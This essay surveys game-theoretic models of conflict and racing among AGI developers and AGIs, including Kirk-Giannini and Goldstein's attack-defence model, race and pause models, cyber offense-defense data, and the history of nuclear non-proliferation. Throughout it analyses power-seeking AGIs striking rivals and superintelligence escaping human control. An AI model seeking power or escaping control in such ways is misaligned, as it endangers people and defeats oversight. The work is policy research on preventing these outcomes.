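In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose by expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, the leader attacks when

p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of failing > value of not attacking.

Leaders expect winning to be worth much more than peace, and a failed attack to be worth somewhat less than peace. Suppose winning is worth 100 and failing 0. A leader that is 92 per cent sure of success then attacks unless it values peace at more than 92. If retaliation lowers the value of failing to −400, the attack is worth only 60, and many more leaders would prefer peace. If failing is instead no worse than peace, any chance of success is reason enough to attack. Trade could help by making failure worse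 than peace, because a failed attacker might lose its trading partners.

The follower should nearly always defend. If defending takes few resources, it is worth trying whenever the follower might finish in time, because a defence that comes too late leaves it no worse off than having none. The follower could also attack, but since it starts late, it would succeed against a leader that defends itself only if its lag plus the time it needs to attack is less than the time the leader needs to defend.

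Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that uncertainty on both sides about who is ahead favours defending, because an AGI that may be behind has less chance of striking first and more reason to fear that its rival is about to strike.

How much this helps depends on how reliable attacks are, as an invented example shows. Let winning be worth 100, coexistence 50 and destruction 0. A controller expects its rival to attack if the rival is ahead and to defend if it is behind. Let c be the controller's confidence that it is ahead, and q the chance that the leader's strike beats the follower's defence. Compared with defending, attacking gains 50 if the controller is ahead and its strike succeeds, which has probability c × q. It loses 50 if the controller is behind and a defence would have saved it, which has probability (1 − c) × (1 − q). Attacking is therefore better when c × q > (1 − c) × (1 − q),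 which simplifies to c + q > 1.

If strikes have only a 30 per cent chance of coming in time, the controller has to be more than 70 per cent sure that it leads. If they have a 92 per cent chance, 8 per cent is enough. So uncertainty about who leads restrains these controllers only if attacks are already unreliable. It restrains them more if they value coexistence more highly. With coexistence worth 90 and a 92 per cent chance of strikes coming in time, a controller would need to be about 44 per cent sure.

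Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping each AGI uncertain about its position and its rivals' capabilities. Political scientists often argue the opposite, that states can strike a bargain and avoid war if they know each other's strength. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that AGIs cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with two reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave for why rational states fight: states have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. A follower's concessions may only strengthen the leader for a later attack.

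One commenter on *The Polarity Problem* suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. Nobody has shown how, but some of the breakable agreements that human controllers already make do last. Secrecy seems a poor way for these controllers to keep the peace. Herd's proposal depends on good communication, and his correspondent wanted strictly enforced transparency. That implies inspections, which would reveal to the leader that it is ahead, but without them the controllers could hardly trust each other's promises.

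### Two effects of adding controllers

Adding more AGIs also favours defending, according to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. An attacker has to beat every rival to win outright, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. Each AGI also faces more potential attackers. If an attacker has a 92 per cent chance of beating each rival, independently of the others, its chance of beating all of them is 85 per cent with two rivals, 51 per cent with eight and less than 2 per cent with forty-nine.

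The rivals' independence matters a lot because one undiscovered flaw could disable them all if they ran the same software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour AGIs that differ from one another, though they concede that this could make it harder to align them all by the same method.

More controllers also mean more people who might start a war, as the earlier arithmetic about Herd's plan showed. If each controller independently had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack, an invented rate lower than the earlier one, the chance of at least one such attack within 50 years would be about 14 per cent with 3 controllers, 36 per cent with 9 and 92 per cent with 50.

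Both effects can hold at once because more rivals make a given attack less likely to leave one winner, but make it more likely that somebody attacks. The table combines the invented yearly rate with the 92 per cent chance of success against each rival, assuming that a failed attack leaves the number of controllers unchanged.

| Controllers | Somebody attacks within 50 years | A given attack beats every rival | Somebody defeats all the others within 50 years |
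|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 85% | 12% |
| 9 | 36% | 51% | 21% |
| 50 | 92% | 2% | 4% |

On these numbers, fifty controllers would be preferable to three if the main fear is a single winner, but three would be preferable if it is war. With obedient AGIs and weapons of mass destruction, even a failed attack might kill a great many people, so avoiding war seems more important, which supports Herd's wish to keep the number of controllers small.

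Each controller's likelihood of attacking may change as controllers are added. A larger group might deter its members better, but nine controllers would be as safe as three only if each were about a third as likely to attack. Deterrence might reduce the risk that much among controllers who calculate their chances, but it is much less likely to do so for the malevolent or foolish ones Herd worries about, or for accidents.

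Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world of several AGIs for a different reason. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, it has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be. The same commenter on *The Polarity Problem* thought this too optimistic, because most AGIs built by similar methods would probably succeed or fail together. The argument is also weaker under intent alignment, where an AGI is as friendly as its controller. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not clearly recommend starting more projects, because each extra one makes it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AGI, or to detect and disable such systems in time.

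### How long attack and defence take

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, based on cybersecurity research. Much of this relies on a model from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), but that model predicts that the advantage shifts from one side to the other as both invest more.

In the model, a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so its expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N.

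If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

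Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps where the attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large enough one can hold the whole border. Partly because of the cost, France left the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, unfinished along the Belgian frontier, and Germany went round it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done noticeably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

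The pattern depends on whether a fully defended point can hold and whether the defender has the resources to defend every point. They think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence probably does not. Biology is also a serious worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. More investment in cyber defence would not help much if the attacker picks the weakest front, as Tyre expects.

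Even when AI helps them find software flaws, defenders are far from fixing them all. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. By early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

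The comparison by VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, makes the repairs look worse than they are. Its total includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it misses anything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported newer Anthropic figures, which list 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed repairs. The confirmed repair rate is therefore about 12 per cent, rather than the 0.6 per cent in VulnCheck's comparison.

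Even 12 per cent is a problem for Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, which counts a flaw as safe as soon as the defender finds it. If defenders find all ten flaws in a system but repair only two, an attacker who also finds all ten can still use eight. Finding more flaws would then never get the defender to the point where further investment helps it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a related worry that organisations behind in technology may still be patching slowly by hand when their attackers have AI.

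The controllers of AGIs would be in a better position than most open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, because they could order repairs to their own systems and have their AGIs do the work. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that a determined owner can work quickly, although the figure does not show how many remain. AI tools may also lead attackers and defenders to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this favours the defender, since an attacker cannot use a flaw once somebody has repaired it.

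Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, studied 495 flaws whose first known use by attackers was in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23 per cent of the flaws were used on or before the day of publication, compared with 29 per cent the year before. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3 per cent, almost the same as the rate for all flaws.

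Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, concludes that access to the best models currently helps defenders more than attackers. That is reasonable for ordinary crime, though some attacks come to light months or years later. It is much weaker evidence about a war between AGIs, because a controller planning one decisive attack would save up unpublished flaws, which do not appear in the data until somebody uses them. The figures of eighty days and 217 repairs are therefore not estimates of the model's attack and defence times.

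*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side has the advantage is useful, because "advantage" can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack. It recommends helping defenders whichever side has the advantage. But helping them only a little might not make the world safer. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on weapons and still fight large wars. When attackers have a big advantage, wars are likelier but shorter and smaller. A short war between AGIs would still be disastrous if the loser lost everything, but the model gives a reason to prefer strong defences to slightly better ones.

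Two of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposals would change the times directly. People could start building defences before their AGI can help. In the first bell-curve example, with an average lag of 60 days, the follower would have to finish its defence at least 57 days sooner, so human engineers would have to do most of the work.

The other proposal is to restrict the AGIs' resources. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins by one day, because lag and defence add up to 101 days. If scarcity makes attack and defence both take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days while lag and defence add up to 126, and the follower survives. This could support an agreement among a few controllers to limit their computing power. But if slower research also made the lag 50% longer, lag and defence would add up to 151.5 days, and the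 leader would win again.

### Human controllers and partial victories

The AGIs in the Lag-Attack-Defense model seek power for themselves, whereas the dispute about limiting proliferation concerns AGIs that obey people. People who would strike only out of fear might not order an attack even if they would win. A government may also need weeks of argument before it starts a war, while it can authorise repairs to its own computers in advance. The delay would lengthen the attack time more than the defence time and help the follower, unless the leader had already delegated the decision to attack to its AGI.

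Attacks and defences in the model are also all or nothing. A successful attack permanently disables its victim, and a completed defence works against every later attack. In reality, an attack might destroy 60 per cent of a rival's chips and leave it weaker but more hostile, and a defence might last only until the next generation of weapons.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing the fixed result with a probability that depends on how much computing power each side uses in the conflict. If the leader uses C₁ and the follower C₂, the leader's chance of winning could be C₁^m/(C₁^m + C₂^m), where m measures how decisive an advantage is. With twice the follower's computing power, the leader wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 89 per cent if m is 3. Nobody knows what m would be for AGIs, but the formula allows a weaker side to survive by luck, which the original model does not. Another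 comment on the draft instead predicts that more realistic models will favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in many more ways than a single attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend their model for conflicts between AGIs and humanity, because these would look more like conventional wars than cyberattacks. The same objection applies when the follower's AGI belongs to a state. Disabling the AGI would not disable that state's army or nuclear weapons, so a leader that won the race in the model might still have to fight a war.

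## Models of when states race and when they pause

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model begins once an AGI exists. Other models cover the earlier race, in which rival teams or states decide how much caution to give up for speed. The disaster in these models is usually an AI system that escapes everyone's control, a danger that Herd and his opponents set aside in their dispute. But the same mathematics applies to any disaster that strikes every player, and a war between AGIs could be one.

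### How many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for weak research by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

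Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(e × n),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. If e and μ are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. A single team has nobody to beat and takes no risk.

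On these numbers, going from three projects to one reduces risk much more than going from ten to three, which seems to favor halting all but one. But the risk also disappears whenever n is no larger than μ/e, so if enmity falls to 0.25, four teams are as safe as one. The model therefore supports limiting the number of projects if their controllers could accept each other's success, and halting all but one if they couldn't.

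Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. If every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the runner-up, and it is reckless when that lead is small. With e and μ at 1, the risk rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

Extra teams can reduce the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

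A newer paper gives more support to keeping the number of AGI projects small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. They take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field. A common rule on research effort would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from a published scenario, so the comparison is more informative than either number. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

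In this model, adding companies makes each one race harder, as long as the total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. If each new company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each company may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

It seems natural to expect that players will hold back if the possible disaster is terrible enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In this model, whose current draft dates from May 2026, two players can each deploy an AGI or wait. The prize is V, the chance that the AGI works safely is π, the investment is I, and D is the cost of ruin to each player. The loser gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

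deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, because a failed AGI ruins the player who waited as well as the one who deployed it. It therefore drops out of the comparison, and deploying is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Suppose the loser gets nothing, π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. Deploying is better than waiting if the prize is worth more than 20, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120. Between 20 and 120, both players prefer to deploy even though the expected value of doing so is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The table shows an example from this range, with a prize of 60.

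| Cost of ruin (D) | Deploying | Waiting | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 20 |

Raising the loss from ruin, D, to 1,000 stretches the region from 20 to 1,020 but makes neither player more careful. Someone deciding for both players would count that loss twice, so with D at 100 they would wait until the prize was worth 220.

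Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If both sides can retaliate, a state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero. Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. Striking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero. With the same numbers, the prize must exceed 120 when D is 100 and 1,020 when D is 1,000. A worse war is a stronger deterrent because each state can avoid it by doing nothing.

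Players who distrust each other's safety work have even more reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45, the smallest prize that would make it deploy falls from 20 to 10. If D is 1,000, it would deploy an AGI worth nothing to stop the rival from going first. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up. If the disaster also persuaded both players that AGI is less safe than they thought, and π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the smallest prize that triggers deployment would rise only from 20 to 40, while the smallest prize that would justify it would rise from 120 to 340.

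### Making the winner pay or share

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a private liability, which doesn't cancel out because only the player who deploys bears it. In the example, raising the deployment point from 20 to 220 requires a liability of 200, twice what one player loses from ruin. Because a fine imposed after human extinction would deter nobody, the developer would have to deposit the money beforehand and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate.

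If a player forfeits its deposit for lacking the certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, the loss is certain and a deposit of 100 would be enough. Under Tan's formula, however, the player loses the deposit only when the AGI fails. Neither amount is realistic. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that a player facing the loss of its independence might willingly sacrifice even a large deposit. The remedy might still work on companies, because their governments can make them pay, but no obvious authority could hold deposits from the US and Chinese governments.

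The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser gets half, nobody gains by being first. Smaller shares help little. In the example, giving the loser a quarter of the prize only raises the deployment point from 20 to 40, and raising it to 220 takes a share of about 45 per cent. If D is 1,000, the share has to be 49.5 per cent. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits of AGI after somebody has built it. Herd's plan also offers outsiders a share, but probably nothing close to half.

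Tan assumes that the winner will dominate the loser economically and militarily, so nobody could make the winner honor a windfall clause. The loser would need to receive its share before the race ended, perhaps through joint ownership of the leading project or regular access to its models. Forethought's proposal that the leader sell model weights to other projects comes closer to this than a promise of future profits would.

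In Tan's model, monitoring helps at first because both players can be careful while they see that neither is close to AGI. But once the slower player sees that its rival is nearly ready, it may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and four variables determine which choice is better for each. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result of the race harder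 to predict.

In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or the permanent loss of human control. This shows that many researchers are worried, but it gives little reason to choose 15 per cent over other figures, and the survey's questions were not about a race between two governments.

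The states can end up in four "worlds". Both race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. Trust is an assurance game, in which each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

Two thresholds separate the worlds when the states are equally capable. The lower one is the value of C at which a state will pause if its rival does, and the higher one is the value at which it will pause even if its rival races. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

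| Equally capable states | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Trust lies between the two values. In the first row, if a catastrophe were five times as bad as winning is good, the states could pause together, but neither would pause alone.

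When one state leads by 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Both race if C is below about 1.4, both pause if it is above about 3.6, and only the laggard races in between.

The 15 per cent figure represents both the danger of the race and its speed, because the formulas assume that a more dangerous race is a faster one. If racing carries a 30 per cent risk, the lower threshold in the first row falls to 0.6, which makes the race easier to call off by agreement, but the higher one rises to 21, which makes it much harder for one state to stop racing on its own.

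Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium, but it supports a limit with strict safety rules at least as well. When both states "pause" in their model, one of them still wins safely and collects the prize. In a real moratorium, nobody would get the prize while the agreement lasted, so the model's pause is closer to two careful projects than to two stopped ones.

They also argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. This evidence suggests that the worry has spread, but it doesn't show how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with losing to a rival, which is what C measures.

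### Whether waiting can still avert ruin

Several researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, have modelled the race between the United States and China. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

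Say A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is more than 16, mutual restraint is stable, because neither gains by breaking it.

But if a country's rival has already accelerated, the country incurs c whatever it does, so its own acceleration adds 16 however large c is. The c term cancels, as it does in Tan's model, so a mutual race is always stable as well. In both models the best response to a rival that races is to race, but the models differ on whether the rival is bound to race.

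Tan attributes this to timing. Abraham and colleagues model countries that choose before the race starts, while Tan's players are already racing and each expects the other to continue. Timing is only part of the explanation, because a player can also stop mid-race. The size of the catastrophe matters as long as one player's restraint makes it less likely.

Suppose Tan's example is changed so that if one player waits, there is some chance that the other waits too and nobody deploys. With a prize of 60, deploying has an advantage of 20, so waiting is better if it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by more than 20. If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting prevents nothing, and deploying is better however large the loss, D, would be. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, waiting is better when D is above 400, and if the chance is 50 per cent, it is better when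 D is above 80. Tan's result is therefore correct for players who are certain that their rival will deploy, but a little doubt can overturn it when the possible loss is as large as extinction.

Restraint can also prevent a disaster by letting the more careful player win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time, and does so safely. That lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12, so a state will pause alone if C is high enough. In Tan's model, a player that waits always loses, so pausing alone can't lower the risk in this way.

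Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that restraint is possible even after a race has begun. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger only while the leader is ahead of what that research can handle, so a leader that pauses reduces the risk for both. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, only pacing, which means advancing at the speed of safety research, is stable. At levels in between, either can last. For example, if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and racing together would raise their profits by 10 per cent a year, pacing together is better for both once the danger of disaster exceeds about 5 per cent a year.

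Pacing becomes harder if the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' teams were safer when they knew less, but those teams make one choice and can't react to each other, so all they learn is how close the race is. Firms that watch each other continuously can slow down together and punish any firm that speeds up.

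Even then, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. In a many-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress each round. With the earlier numbers, c at 10, and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint lasts only if countries earn at least 0.7 more per round at the normal pace than by cheating. If the chance is 50 per cent, they must earn at least 6 more.

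Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but conclude that the United States should not race, for three reasons. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. And if it stayed under control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

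In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections could be far from perfect. This low threshold depends mostly on the payoff of 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure.

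In another example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the world. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds. If inspections reduced the 20 per cent to 5, holding back would be safer, even though superintelligence would be no less dangerous.

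*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a rule for when restraint is stable. The chance of losing control has to exceed 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect these thresholds, but it matters once the rival has started to build, because the fear of losing is then the only reason to follow. A commenter added that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing would value winning much more and so accept more risk.

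### One project, a few or none

Halting all other projects would end the race in any of these models, since the remaining project would have no rivals. But the models leave out what it would take to make a nuclear power stop. They also support the worry that rivals would race harder if they expected to be stopped, because players in the models by Tan and by Roussel and colleagues are least willing to wait when the winner takes all. Root (2026), also at RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that both sides sabotage each other in a simple US–China game. Adding risks that build up for both sides could create the conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

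A limit on proliferation would reduce the number of racers but wouldn't stop the race, because two are enough for Tan's suicide region. The remaining racers would also need a common rule on speed, like Gan's, or a way of sharing the prize. Such rules should be easier to keep in a small group. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which extends Tan's model to more players, points out that a few labs can see when one of them breaks an agreement, though they would still have to pay to negotiate and check it.

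One of Gan's results, by contrast, is that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This would help if a careless race were the only danger, but it would wreck Herd's plan, because everyone else could read the findings too. The members of a limit could perhaps get some of the same benefit by sharing research only among themselves.

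It is also unclear how evenly matched the members should be. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower survives only if it is close behind the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states are the most tempted to race, and if the catastrophe looks bad enough, having a clear leader makes it easier to get both to pause. A limit that kept followers close to the leader to protect them would therefore need firmer rules on speed.

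In several of the models, a moratorium is stable if the players think a catastrophe would be bad enough and can see that the others are complying. It is most fragile when AGI is near, so an agreement made early would have a better chance of lasting than one made in the last few months before AGI.

Nearly all these results come from two-player games. The main exceptions are by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues, and both find that extra players usually add danger. Tan thinks the cancellation would still hold in a larger race, while Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. The altered version of Tan's example suggests that this room could shrink quickly. If each rival has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding back, and a single deployment is enough to risk ruin, a player with one rival waits if D is above 80. With three rivals, D has to be above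 320, and with nine, above about 20,000. This problem is as serious for a moratorium as for a limit, since a moratorium has to restrain everyone who could otherwise build AGI.

The controllers in Herd's plan have obedient systems, so the shared disaster they would have to fear is a war. If every controller could retaliate, Tan's nuclear formula would describe them better than the AGI formula. Tan rejects this comparison, arguing that the first AGI would leave the loser unable to retaliate. That is an assumption of the model, and it is least convincing when the loser still has nuclear submarines at sea.

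## The record of nuclear weapons in nine states

Nuclear weapons are the closest real precedent for the world hoped for in Herd, one with few AGIs. They have spread more slowly than many people expected, though some of the reasons may not apply to AGI.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In a presidential debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012).

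| Date of forecast | Year it referred to | Nuclear states feared | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI): the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Israel has never admitted having the bomb but probably had it by 1967. India tested a device in 1974, and North Korea, the newest nuclear state, first tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

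Kennedy was warning as much as predicting. His statement, as quoted in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, includes the condition "unless we are successful". Governments then worked hard to prevent what he described, which partly explains why fewer states have the bomb than he predicted. He may also have overestimated how many states wanted it. About thirty have at least explored building one, and most of them stopped.

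### What kept the number small

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosion, and weapons makers usually raise this to about 90 per cent, which takes thousands of centrifuges. Producing plutonium takes a reactor, and separating it from the spent fuel takes a chemical plant. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide for long.

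Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states don't divert material from civilian plants to weapons, but they have missed a good deal. Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and outsiders learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then gained wider powers in the states that agreed to them.

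Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built a bomb, but they had less reason to because the United States had promised to defend them. In the 1970s, the United States also pressured South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons work.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these arrangements into a bargain. It recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear states. All other members forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

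The nuclear states have kept their promise badly. They had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use had risen by about 130 in a year. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. SIPRI reports that in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members ended a review conference without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

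Herd's plan would also ask outsiders to accept a lasting inequality in return for promised benefits. Most countries have tolerated a poorly kept promise about nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, which is encouraging. But most of them had little use for the weapon they gave up, whereas a country without AGI could fall behind in medicine, science and almost every industry. Outsiders would probably demand much more in return for giving up AGI, and sooner.

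### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control the bomb came while only one state had it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. All national weapons programmes would end. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

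The Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb, wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then negotiate the controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

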